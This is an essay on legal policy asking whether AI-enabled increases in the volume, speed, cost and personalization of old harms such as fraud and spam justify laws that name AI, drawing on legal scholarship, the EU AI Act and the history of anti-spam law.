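# When a cheaper, faster or larger version of an old harm calls for rules that name AI

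## What changes when an old harm becomes cheap

Fraud, computer break-ins, surveillance and manipulation are all older than artificial intelligence, and most legal systems already punish or regulate them. AI lets people attempt these harms more often, faster and for less money, and tailor them more closely to each target. Some legislatures have responded with rules that name AI, meaning laws whose application depends on whether somebody used, made or sold an AI system. The usual alternative is a technology-neutral rule, which describes conduct or a result and applies whatever tool the offender used.

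A fraudster finds out where a retired teacher banks and writes her a convincing letter in the bank's name. A second fraudster uses a program to research a hundred thousand people in the same way and send each of them an equally convincing letter. Each letter is the same kind of deception. Criminal law already separates the two offenders to some extent, since courts commonly consider the number of victims and the money lost, which they can do without asking how the letters were written. So treating the second fraudster differently because of the program needs some other justification. Perhaps nobody could have run the second fraud by hand, and lawmakers never had to plan for it. Or perhaps the police and the banks can handle dozens of such letters but not a hundred thousand.

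### Volume, unit cost, speed and personalization

People tend to use "scale" to describe four different changes, and a rule that deals with one may not affect the others.

Volume is the number of attempts, such as a hundred thousand letters where there used to be one. Unit cost is the money and time that one more attempt takes, and it can matter even when volume stays low. A schoolboy who fabricates one nude picture of a classmate adds almost nothing to the total, but a few years ago he would have needed skill with image software, and now he needs only an app. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the International AI Safety Report of 2026 as saying that many of these tools "are free or low-cost, require no technical expertise ...". Speed is the time from the start of an attempt to the damage. An intruder who gets from the first stolen password to the customer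 database in ten minutes may be gone before anyone reads the alarm. Personalization is how closely an attempt fits its target, as when a letter to a teacher mentions her branch and her late husband's name.

The four often occur together, but not always. For decades, junk mail had volume and a low unit cost with hardly any personalization, while a swindler who courts one widow for a year has only personalization. Fraudsters used to have to choose between cheap volume and personalization, and much of the worry about AI is that they no longer do.

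In a better-known list, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders name speed, scale, scope and sophistication as the dimensions in which AI can beat people at a task (*Where AI Provides Value*, Schneier on Security, 2025). They were writing about jobs rather than crimes, so their list only loosely matches the four changes. Speed is the same in both. Scale means doing in millions of places at once what a person does well in one, and because their example is targeted advertising, it covers personalization as well as volume. Scope means that one system can do many different things passably, such as writing in any language and style, and sophistication means weighing more factors than a person can keep in mind. Both help a fraudster personalize. Unit cost is not on their list, though most of the list depends on it. They also remark that AI does not have to outdo a skilled human,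 because being adequate and scalable is enough, and this applies directly to harm.

Schneier's larger claim is that a change in degree can become a change in kind. His plainest example comes from a 2024 talk published on Schneier on Security as *How AI Will Change Democracy*. Suing somebody is expensive, so filing a lawsuit shows the other side that the plaintiff is serious. If AI brings the cost down to nothing, filing no longer shows this, and so many more people sue that the courts cannot keep up, even if each suit is proper. This is a forecast, but it shows that the strong form of the argument requires an effect that appears only at volume. Much of the legal dispute depends on whether AI has such an effect or only adds to the old harm.

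### A protection that nobody enacted

Even though fraud was already illegal, a legislature may have reason to care that it has become cheaper to commit, because law is only one of the things that hold people back. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) builds on this point, which comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Markets also restrain people through prices, social norms through disapproval, and the physical and technical world by making some things hard to do. All of these constraints work by making an act more burdensome.

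Some physical barriers, such as fences, are there on purpose. Others are by-products of the state of technology. Surden calls these "latent structural constraints"; a plainer name is practical barriers. He argues that where a practical barrier already stops some unwanted conduct, lawmakers have no reason to forbid it, and usually nobody thinks to. The lack of a law looks like a decision to permit the conduct, but it may only mean that the question never came up. When a new technology makes the conduct easier, people start doing it, and no law forbids it. For the people the barrier protected, Surden argues, the effect is much as if the legislature had repealed a statute, except that no legislature voted on it.

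One of his examples is court records. A typical case can produce hundreds or thousands of documents, some containing social security numbers and bank details. The files were public, but anyone who wanted a particular number had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the boxes and read through the paper, so hardly anyone did it on a large scale. Once courts put searchable files online, anyone could find the same information with a few keystrokes, even though the rule that made the files public had not changed.

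Fraud is a harder fit, because it was always regulated. Surden's remarks on copyright offer a closer comparison. Copying books without permission was illegal long before the photocopier, but it was also limited by being slow and needing expensive equipment. Photocopiers, personal computers and the internet removed those limits without changing the law. The labour of writing a good letter limited fraud in the same way.

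The loss of a barrier also leaves the law with more to prevent than it can easily handle. A barrier stops an act beforehand, while the law can only deter it by threatening punishment. Surden, following the economist Gary Becker, calculates the size of that threat as the chance of detection times the chance of conviction times the penalty. If attempts go up a hundredfold and the number of detectives stays the same, the chance of detecting each attempt falls, and the threat shrinks even though the penalty is unchanged. This need not happen. A hundred thousand letters from one program may leave a better trail than the same number from separate crooks, and one arrest could end them all, so the effect depends on whether the attempts share a source that the police can reach.

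AI can also make it easier for the authorities to enforce the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that most laws assume human limits and only partial enforcement. Nearly every driver breaks some traffic rule, as Schneier on Security points out, and a system that spotted every violation and issued every ticket would change how everyone drives. The practical barrier here is the shortage of police officers, which protects the public from full enforcement.

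Surden's argument has limits, some of which he acknowledges. Lawmakers can use it to identify where a protection has disappeared, but it doesn't settle whether the protection was worth having, which he leaves to policy. Practical barriers also block useful conduct along with harmful conduct. The difficulty of searching paper files kept out identity thieves, but also tenants who wanted to know whether their landlord often sued people. Surden therefore warns against simply rebuilding the old barrier in law. He proposes three questions instead: which barrier the technology lowers, which unwanted conduct that barrier was holding back, and what else could hold back that conduct without restricting the useful conduct.

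Surden's argument also doesn't require the replacement to name the technology. His test case was the radio tag that shops attach to goods, which could let a stranger trace a discarded can back to its buyer. His reasoning supports either of two rules that legislators could pass: a technology-neutral ban on linking purchases to people by any means, or a rule that names the tag and requires encryption in every one.

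### Compared with which tools, and after which defences?

A technology can make an old harm easier to commit yet add little harm, if the harm was already easy to commit or if existing defences stop most of the extra attempts. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provides a test for this in the case of open models, whose developers let anyone download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It defines marginal risk as the extent to which these models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models, or older technologies such as web search, already allow. The same test applies to AI in general if we compare it with the tools people had before it.

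The test has six steps, which the bank letter can illustrate. The analyst first states the threat and who is behind it, such as a small gang with no inside knowledge of the bank. The second step is to assess the risk that exists without AI, since gangs wrote such letters before. The third is to consider existing defences. If the letter goes by email, a spam filter may catch it whether a person or a model wrote it. The fourth step, after these, is to look for evidence that the model adds to the risk that remains. The fifth is to assess how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using AI themselves, and the last is to state the assumptions honestly.

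In this test, volume matters mainly through its effect on defences. A filter that blocks one kind of message can block many more of them with little extra work, but a fraud desk with six employees can't absorb a large increase in cases so easily. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which may overwhelm the police who enforce the law against it.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own analysis of two cases, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fabricated sexual images. The judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024, when they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in using open models this way. They also assumed that defenders would keep the better tools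 and that improving models would not change the balance between attackers and defenders. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available. Without such a comparison, neither side can put a number on the added risk, and the lack of one is not evidence that the risk is small.

Even an accurate percentage increase can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A modest percentage increase in a harm as common as fraud can mean many more victims.

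The choice of baseline matters even more. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a comparison with the world before modern AI from a comparison with the riskiest models already available, and notes that developers are inconsistent about which they use. With the second baseline, every new model can look safe while the total risk rises. If ten releases in a row each raise some harm by 5%, and each developer compares its model only with the one before, no developer reports an increase of more than 5%, but the harm grows by 63%. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that some companies' safety policies go further and allow them to weaken their own safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. One reason, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is that fixed historical standards could handicap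 development if others go ahead with fewer safeguards.

That may be a fair consideration for a company deciding whether to release one more model. But a legislature deciding whether AI has changed an old harm enough to need its own rule has to compare the world with all these models to the world before them.

### The rules on offer

Rules that name AI differ a good deal in what they do. There are six main forms:

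- A clarification that an old law covers AI. The U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), a House bill, would write deception by means of AI into the definitions of mail fraud and wire fraud, according to a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, its sponsor.
- A new offence. Italy now punishes with one to five years in prison anyone who causes unjust harm by spreading deceptive AI-made images, video or voices of a person without consent, as Apa and Marchisotti (2025) describe in *Italy enacts comprehensive AI law that establishes human authorship requirement*.
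- A higher penalty. The same American bill would raise the maximum fines for several kinds of fraud to between $1 million and $2 million, with maximum prison terms of 20 to 30 years where the offender used AI, as reported in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025).
- A disclosure duty. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable format, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.
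- A ban on a tool. On that same day an EU prohibition on AI "nudification" took effect, which the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).
- A duty on model developers. The AI Act obliges the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and METR (2025), an evaluation group, has published a template for the safety policy such a company might write.

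The alternatives do not depend on AI. The simplest is to prosecute the fraud under general law. Another is to impose a duty at a choke point, a place that many instances of a harm must pass through, such as a bank that has to hold a suspicious transfer or a platform that has to take down an image. A legislature can also cap volume, for example by limiting calls per hour, or charge a fee for each filing. Such a fee deliberately recreates a practical barrier and, like the old one, also burdens honest people. The last option is better defence, such as stronger filters and faster repair of software flaws, which may need public money more than a new prohibition.

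These options would affect the two fraudsters differently. A higher penalty for using AI would reach the man who has a chatbot polish his one letter to the teacher, but miss someone who sends a hundred thousand crude letters from an ordinary template. Lawyers would call such a rule over-inclusive if it catches conduct no worse than the usual kind, and under-inclusive if it misses conduct that is worse. Italy's general provision on heavier sentences is more precise. By Apa and Marchisotti's account, it applies when the AI served as an insidious means or made the consequences of the crime worse. It therefore depends on the effect as well as the tool, but still not on the number of letters. A cap or a fee does depend on that number, and needs no definition of AI. But a cap does nothing against a single letter that is cheap, quick and perfectly fitted to its reader, so the teacher's protection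 will have to come from her bank or the general law of fraud.

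## The legal dispute over rules that name a technology

In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that lawyers had no more need for that subject than for a "law of the horse." He took the phrase from a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school, who was proud that the school taught no such course. Many cases involve horses, including disputes over sales, races, kicks and veterinary care. Contract law governs the sale of a horse, and tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, governs injuries from a kick. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook argued that a course on all these cases would be shallow, and that students would understand them better if they studied contracts and torts.

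He also argued that lawmakers understood computer networks poorly, so any special rules they wrote would probably be wrong. He advised them to make the general rules clear, create property rights where none existed, make bargaining easier, and let people arrange the rest themselves.

Lawrence Lessig, whose account of what restrains people informs Surden's idea of practical barriers, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). He argued that studying cyberspace reveals a general limit of law, because the design of a place affects how much a law can achieve there. He did not ask for a separate body of law for every invention. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, so a ban on selling pornography to children is fairly easy to apply in a shop. In the 1990s a website could not see its visitors, so the same ban achieved far less online. Lessig wanted lawmakers to consider the software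 as well as the statute. They could, for example, have browsers signal that a child was using them and require websites to respect the signal.

Easterbrook asked which principles should decide a case once it reaches court, while Lessig asked what keeps most such cases from arising. Both could be right about the fraudster with his hundred thousand letters, because fraud law is enough to convict him, but a practical barrier used to keep him from trying.

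### The case for general law

The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, takes Easterbrook's side and applies it to AI. "Fraud is still fraud," he writes, and the old rules about rights, duties and remedies still work. He concedes that new technology very often calls for some legal innovation, but he expects this will usually mean working out how existing law fits the new facts, which courts do all the time.

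Dickinson's best example of a harm that needs no new legislation is defamation by chatbot. OpenAI's ChatGPT wrongly stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law can apply even though no human composed that sentence, because liability depends on who published a false statement and whether they were at fault, not on who wrote the words. An American telephone company faced liability for a misprint in its directory that changed a repair shop's slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear". Drawing on the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, Dickinson concludes that an AI company is liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if the company learned of it, could have corrected it and kept publishing it.

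Dickinson also thinks that legislation would do damage, mainly because of how legislatures and agencies work. One problem is that they know too little. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that a good rule for self-driving cars would require knowledge of the sensors and software, and of how much risk people in different towns will accept for convenience. Much of this knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and some of it does not exist until they have to choose. Scientists still disagree about moderate drinking after at least a century of interest, so he sees little hope of wise statutes on generative AI. If fully accepted, this argument would count against most safety legislation, including speed limits. Judges also know no more about AI than legislators do. Their mistakes usually do less damage because they rule on one dispute at a time, with the facts in front of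 them, but they see only the disputes that somebody brings.

Large companies also tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them. They care intensely about the wording, while each voter has little at stake, and legislators need their technical advice. Dickinson describes how lobbyists softened California's consumer privacy act of 2018, though he admits that it still extended people's rights. The act's compliance costs were likely to burden small firms most. In Mississippi, the small network Bluesky stopped operating after the state required social media platforms to verify their users' ages.

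No agency can act on every violation, so officials choose whom to pursue, and the more conduct a law covers, the more freedom they have to pick targets they dislike. Dickinson's main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking statute that came to threaten people who broke office computer policies. Outdated rules also tend to stay in force, because to revise one, an American agency must produce analyses, take comments and prepare for lawsuits. Dickinson therefore prefers broad standards, such as reasonable care, which courts can apply to new situations. But broad wording also becomes outdated, and he notes that although Congress tried to draft the Copyright Act of 1976 without tying it to particular technologies, home video recorders and digital streaming still produced disputes that nobody had foreseen.

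The rest of his case is historical. Novels, magazines and comic books all provoked fears that now look silly, and the threat of regulation led comic book publishers to censor themselves for decades. The printing press is a more serious example. English monarchs at first relied on punishing people after they had printed sedition, but copies had already spread by the time officials found a pamphlet and its printer. So the Crown licensed printers and required approval before publication.

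The Crown argued from the volume and speed of printing, and it was right that the press had outpaced the old form of punishment. The licensing system was bad because it suppressed criticism of the king. The episode is therefore evidence that a government can abuse its control of a choke point, but it doesn't show that worries about volume are mere panic.

Passenger lifts are an odder precedent. As they spread in the nineteenth century, courts decided most accident cases under the ordinary law of negligence. In 1895 a Wisconsin court refused to treat lifts as imminently dangerous because they were in such universal use. Legislatures then passed laws specific to lifts. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating a lift that went faster than 200 feet per minute, and New York barred women from operating one before seven in the morning. These rules illustrate Dickinson's point well,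 but other statutes of the time required safety clutches and automatic doors, and he does not examine whether those saved lives. We can't judge how often early laws are foolish without also counting the sensible ones.

### Why technology makes a poor target

The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses makes a more conceptual objection. She argues that "technology" is a poor target for law because the usual reasons for regulating, such as preventing injury or protecting privacy, apply whatever tool people use. She thinks lawmakers should focus on technological change, because legislators wrote the existing law with older possibilities in mind. She distinguishes four problems that such change can cause: people may want a new law to ban, restrict or encourage a new activity; it may be unclear how the old law applies; the old law may now cover too much or too little; and the old law may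 be obsolete.

Only the first of these problems suggests a need for a rule about the new technology, and even then the rule might describe the activity instead. Lawmakers can usually solve the other three by amending the general law. For example, a statute that punishes only impersonation by forged signature would not cover someone who clones a voice, but the legislature could fix this by forbidding impersonation by any means.

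Bennett Moses wrote in a 2005 article that "language cannot be completely technology-neutral" (quoted in Crootof and Ard, *Structuring Techlaw*, 2021). No drafter can write a precise rule that also covers every future technical variation.

A liability rule that applies only to AI can also discourage people from using safer tools. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott argues in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) that the law should generally avoid treating people and machines differently when they do the same job. Suppose a taxi company with human drivers has ten serious crashes per million trips, and courts find the driver negligent in four of them. An automated fleet has six serious crashes per million trips. If the taxi company is liable only for negligence but the automated fleet is liable for every crash (strict liability), the automated fleet pays for six crashes and the taxi company for four, even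 though the automated fleet is safer.

This is a good argument about accidents, but it applies only indirectly to deliberate harm, since nobody minds discouraging automated fraud. It matters for defences against fraud. If a bank is liable for every mistake of an automated filter but only for careless mistakes by its staff, it may keep relying on the staff even when the filter catches more. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed one way to avoid this problem. An AI system would count as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the people and machines that do the same task.

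Dickinson mentions this proposal among several that courts could adopt. He also considers strict liability a workable option for AI systems that physically injure people. But a court that adopted strict liability only for AI would be making a rule that names AI. He therefore objects partly to who makes the rule, and less to naming AI than his title suggests.

### More of the same harm, or a new one

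The main answer is that a general rule may describe each act correctly and still fail to address the combined effect of many such acts. McKenna and Hartzog (2026), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, distinguish two meanings of scale. "Scale is more" means that the same kind of effect grows with the amount of an activity, though not necessarily in proportion. "Scale is different" means that a new kind of effect appears beyond some amount.

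McKenna and Hartzog illustrate the difference with herd immunity. Once enough people are vaccinated, a disease can no longer spread through the population, but no single vaccination has this effect. They add that a country which reaches 80% of the necessary rate has not achieved 80% of herd immunity. That is true of the threshold, although vaccination slows an infection well before that point. Many apparent thresholds are like this. The effect grows gradually until somebody notices it, so the line between "more" and "different" can be hard to draw.

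"More" can be enough to change a legal result. American courts often think about negligence with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). A party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L.

Suppose that each fraudulent letter has a 1% chance of costing a bank customer $8,000, so the expected loss is $80 per letter. Suppose also that the bank could stop these losses with a system that holds suspicious transfers and costs $2 million a year. If customers get 500 letters a year, the expected loss is $40,000, and the bank may reasonably do without the system. If they get 100,000, the expected loss is $8 million, and doing without it is negligent. The expected loss exceeds the cost of the system once customers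 get more than 25,000 letters a year, although each letter does the same kind of harm as before.

The result depends on whether the cost of the precaution rises with the number of letters. The system in this example costs the same however many letters arrive. If the bank instead had to pay an investigator $90 per letter, the burden would rise in step with the expected loss, and more letters would not change which was larger. Volume strengthens the case for a precaution mainly when the precaution gets cheaper per attempt, as software usually does.

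The formula counts in Dickinson's favour because it is an old, general standard that becomes more demanding as attempts multiply, without any mention of AI. But general law has also responded to volume by refusing claims. McKenna and Hartzog cite the economic loss rule, under which courts refuse negligence claims for financial losses that do not follow from injury or damage to property. The usual justification is that liability would otherwise grow too large for the parties and the courts to handle. This rule might well defeat a customer's negligence claim against the bank, whatever the result under the formula. A legislature that wanted the bank to pay would then have to pass a statute, though the statute could refer to banks and transfers without mentioning AI.

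New kinds of effect are harder for general law to deal with. McKenna and Hartzog describe four changes that scale can bring.

The people affected may change. A lender can learn from data its customers shared and then turn away applicants who shared none. If the law protects only the people whose data the lender collected, these applicants have no claim under it.

New problems may also emerge. When one employer rejects a candidate for an arbitrary reason, she can apply to another, whose reasons will be different. But the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have argued that if every employer buys the same screening program, one arbitrary reason can shut her out of a whole occupation, even though each rejection looks the same as before.

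Scale can undermine an assumption behind the law. Privacy law often relies on asking people for consent, which makes sense for one request. But a person who gets hundreds of requests can't consider any of them properly, so each consent means less than it used to. Surden's example of public court records is similar.

The last change concerns remedies. A lawsuit may work against one liar but be useless against automated lying on a large scale. In other cases, scale makes a remedy possible. Copyright holders cannot sue millions of people who copy a film, but they may be able to sue the service that carries the copies.

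This fourth change doesn't fit the definition well. McKenna and Hartzog say that "scale is different" refers to the effects of an activity, and that a change in the legal response alone does not qualify. Yet the hundred thousand bank letters could require a new remedy without causing a new kind of harm. The victims lose money, as fraud victims always have, and the only change is that the police can't investigate every case. This is a "more" problem that needs a different solution, and most of the worry about cheap fraud seems to be of this type.

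McKenna and Hartzog argue that lawmakers who treat every problem as "more" of an old one make three kinds of mistake. They may fail to recognize a harm because each instance is trivial. With deceptive web designs, known as dark patterns, one hidden "cancel" button wastes a minute, but thousands of them make people distrust the internet. Lawmakers may also frame the harm badly. If they think of cryptocurrency only as a financial product, they will assign it to the financial regulator and overlook the pollution from the electricity it uses. And they may intervene too late, after people have come to depend on the technology.

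McKenna and Hartzog favour early restrictions on some technologies, above all facial recognition, because they fear acting too late. A few cameras misidentify a few people, but if cameras were everywhere they could end anonymity in public, and McKenna and Hartzog doubt that anyone could restore it. Dickinson wants innovation to come first and legal restrictions to follow once somebody has shown harm. Who is right in a given case depends largely on whether the damage can be undone. A legislature that waits too long on fraud can still pass a law next year, though this won't help people who have already lost their savings. Waiting is riskier if the technology will by then be in every doorbell and airport.

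The same reasoning can support less regulation, as McKenna and Hartzog themselves warn. People may have no defence against a practice while it is rare, but they learn to expect it once it becomes common. Electric cars were dangerous at first because pedestrians listened for engines, so regulators required the cars to make an artificial noise. If nearly all cars become quiet, pedestrians may stop relying on their ears, and the noise may no longer be necessary. People may similarly learn to distrust unexpected letters from their bank, which would protect them from fraud but make it harder for the bank to reach them with a real warning.

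### When a specific rule works better

The novelty of a harm doesn't by itself justify naming the technology behind it in law. The argument for naming it is often that the rule will be clearer. Crootof and Ard compare four rules for a park, which ban AK-47s, guns, weapons, and any activity that might hurt others. The first is easy to apply but doesn't cover other rifles. The last will cover weapons that nobody has invented yet, but it may also cover sports such as cricket. Technological neutrality is therefore a matter of degree, and more flexible rules leave more uncertainty about what they cover.

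Broad rules also give more power to the officials who apply them. A legislature that bans guns has settled most of the question itself, but if it bans dangerous activities, a police officer and later a judge must decide what counts as dangerous. Crootof and Ard see the choice between specific and neutral wording as partly a choice about who should make such decisions. A specific rule works better if the danger is already well understood, if people need to know in advance what they may do, or if nobody trusts the officials who would apply a vague one. That last condition is awkward for Dickinson, who worries about selective enforcement but recommends broad standards, which can give officials even more discretion.

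A rule can be clear without naming a technology. Crootof and Ard point out that a town's ban on any noise above 50 decibels at night is precise and names no technology, while a rule telling people to use leaf blowers courteously names one and is still vague. Much of the clarity that people expect from a rule about AI could come instead from a numerical limit, such as a maximum number of calls per hour.

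A legislature can also set a specific rule to expire unless it is renewed, or let an agency grant exceptions. American copyright law bans breaking digital locks, but officials consider requests for exemptions every three years. By 2021 they had granted exemptions for fourteen classes of works. Expiry dates and exceptions partly address the complaint about outdated rules, although critics say the copyright procedure serves the public poorly.

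Who has to ask for a change also matters. If the law permits a new technology by default, the people it harms must organize and persuade a legislature to act, whereas if the law restricts it, the companies that profit from it must do the persuading. Crootof and Ard stress that these groups differ in size, concentration and political power, so a mistake in one direction may be easier to correct than a mistake in the other. Large companies are usually better organized, which supports a cautious first rule, because they have the most reason to object to it and are best able to get it changed. Dickinson's point about capture still applies, though, since they may get it changed in ways that keep out smaller rivals.

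The EU's AI Act is the largest test so far of how neutral a law that names a technology can be. Its drafters called it technology-neutral, meaning that it was neutral among AI techniques, not that it applied whatever tool people used. It defined AI broadly and set most duties according to what a system was for, such as screening job applicants, rather than how it worked. The European Commission proposed the act in this form in 2021 and expected it to be future-proof.

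Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A general-purpose model can screen job applicants, write poems or draft a letter from a bank, so a law organized around particular uses placed few duties on the company that built it. Legislators added separate duties for such models. All their developers must provide technical documentation and a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack.

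Without these additions, the act would have been partly out of date when it came into force in August 2024. The specific provisions made the law more durable, contrary to what supporters of neutrality expect. The threshold may be less durable, because it uses the amount of computation as a stand-in for what a model can do, and a developer who gets the same ability from less computation falls below it. The Commission can adjust the number without a new act of parliament, which makes the rule easier to update but gives elected legislators less control over it.

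### Enforcement capacity and the choice of trigger

"Fraud is still fraud" correctly implies that AI hasn't made deception lawful, but it doesn't address the complaint that the police can investigate only a few of a hundred thousand cases. Developing the law case by case also works badly if hardly any cases reach a court. This problem mostly doesn't arise in Dickinson's examples, because the defendant is easy to find. OpenAI and Meta have addresses, money and lawyers, and a person whom their chatbots defame has a strong reason to sue. A gang that sends fraudulent letters hides its address, and a victim who has lost $300 will rarely hire a lawyer to find it.

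He acknowledges that agencies have limited means, noting that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can police only some of the dark patterns in online shops. But he uses this shortage mainly to show that enforcement will be selective, which does not answer the original complaint.

A shortage of police capacity doesn't by itself justify a rule that names AI. A new offence of fraud by AI gives the police no more detectives, and it may add to their work, because a prosecutor would have to prove that a machine wrote the letter. Heavier penalties deter only people who think they might get caught. A rule that names AI would help with capacity only if it reduced the work per case or prevented many cases at once. A duty on model developers to detect and cut off customers who run frauds might do this, if enough of the fraud passes through a few developers. McKenna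 and Hartzog similarly argue that the right response to misinformation depends on whether a hundred people or a million are behind it. If a million people run small frauds with models on their own computers, banks are better placed than developers to stop them.

The claim that "scale is different" is also weaker support for rules that name AI than it may seem. If an effect depends on the amount of an activity, the natural trigger for a rule is that amount. McKenna and Hartzog suggest such rules themselves. They point to a bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would put special duties on the largest platforms, for instance those with more than 50 million monthly US users, and they suggest making a technology more expensive to use as its scale grows. Several of their examples, including consent forms and dark patterns, would cause the same trouble without AI.

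A fraudster can evade a volume threshold by splitting letters among fifty accounts, and a threshold may take effect too late if the damage is hard to reverse. In such cases it can be reasonable to name the technology, if its use is a good proxy for high volume. Facial recognition comes close, because hardly any other tool can identify everyone in a crowd, and a rule that names it will cover little else. A text generator is a poor proxy, because a fraud rule that names it will cover someone who generates a single letter and miss someone who sends thousands written without it.

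### Who may write the rules

In the United States the dispute has also become one over which level of government may regulate AI. Dickinson cites a count of about 1,000 AI bills in state and federal legislatures in the first four months of 2025. In May of that year the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from the budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order he also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money and asked officials to draft a federal statute that would preempt (override) state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so the plan depended on the courts and Congress.

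The House's moratorium made an exception for general laws that treated AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions. A state could have kept prosecuting fraud by chatbot under its ordinary fraud statute, but a law written specifically for chatbots would have been at risk. The moratorium would have turned Easterbrook's advice about good lawmaking into a legal limit on the states. States could have partly avoided that limit by rewriting their laws in neutral terms, which might have improved some of them. But they could not easily have rewritten a duty on AI developers this way, because there may be no comparable system for it to cover.

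Supporters of general law have reasons to take either side of this dispute. Fifty different sets of AI rules are expensive to follow, and Dickinson's argument about capture suggests that the largest companies would cope best. But his argument from ignorance also applies to Congress. If nobody knows which rules will work, there is some reason to let California and Texas try different ones, especially if Congress has no rule to replace them.

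## Junk email and automated phone calls

Congress has twice passed a law because machines had made unwanted contact cheap. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 deals mainly with automated phone calls, and the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 deals with junk email. Both are old enough to show how such rules fare over time. CAN-SPAM applies to commercial email however the sender produced it, but the core of the telephone act applies only if the caller used a certain kind of dialling machine or a certain kind of voice.

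### What CAN-SPAM did

CAN-SPAM lets companies email strangers without asking first. Each commercial message must have accurate sender details, an honest subject line, a notice that it is an advertisement, a postal address and an easy way to opt out, according to GDPRLocal's *USA e-mail marketing rules under the CAN-SPAM Act*. The sender has ten business days to act on an opt-out. These rules apply no matter who or what wrote the message, so the act already covers advertisements written by a chatbot.

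The Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general enforce the CAN-SPAM Act. Recipients cannot sue under it, as *A Legal Guide to PRIVACY AND DATA SECURITY 2026* (2026) explains, though internet providers can. Revision Legal's *Email Marketing Laws CAN-SPAM Compliance Explained* gives a maximum penalty of $51,744 for each email. The largest penalty the commission has obtained under the act, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Gets Record Penalty in CAN-SPAM Enforcement Action*, is $2.95 million, which equals the maximum penalty for about 57 emails.

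Verkada, which sells security cameras, paid the penalty. It had sent too many emails, with no working opt-out and no postal address. Verkada was easy to find and able to pay, unlike the worst spammers. In 2009 Facebook won $711 million from Sanford Wallace, a notorious spammer, and immediately said it did not expect to receive most of the money. Wallace did not go to prison until 2016.

So the act mostly changed the behaviour of lawful businesses. The unsubscribe link in a shop's newsletter usually works, which helps people who get a lot of newsletters. A seller of counterfeit pills who sends his advertisements through other people's hijacked computers is already breaking several laws, so he has little reason to add a postal address.

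### Filters, banks and the spammer's margin

To find out what such a seller earns, Kanich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, took over part of the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked home computers that was sending spam on its operators' instructions. They took control of some of the machines that relayed these instructions and changed the links in the spam to lead to a copy of an online pharmacy. The copy recorded each attempt to buy something and then showed an error, so nobody paid.

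Over 26 days the botnet sent nearly 350 million of these messages. Mail servers accepted about a quarter of them, roughly 10,500 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million messages sent. The orders came to about $2,730, less than $8 per million messages. Hiring somebody to send spam at the time cost nearly $80 per million, ten times what these messages brought in, so the researchers suspected that Storm's operators were advertising for themselves. They warned against generalizing from their measurements of one campaign by one botnet.

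With margins like these, a small rise in the cost of each attempt can make the business unprofitable. Suppose a filter stops 99% of messages, and an improved version stops 99.5%. Half as many get through, so sales fall by half. The spammer can make up the loss by sending twice as many, but this is only worthwhile if another million messages cost him less than the few dollars they earn. Sending in bulk also makes spam easier to detect, because a large email provider can see the same message arriving in thousands of inboxes at once.

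Filters cost money too, and they don't catch everything. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, counting both the defences and the time people spent on messages that got through. They put the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertised at about $200 million. Society lost about $100 for every dollar the spammers took in, and the true ratio was probably higher, because the estimate compares American costs with worldwide revenue. By their estimate, car theft costs society between $7 and $30 for each dollar the thief gains. In McKenna and Hartzog's terms, spam is a case of "scale is more", because no single message does much damage but the total was large enough to justify doing something.

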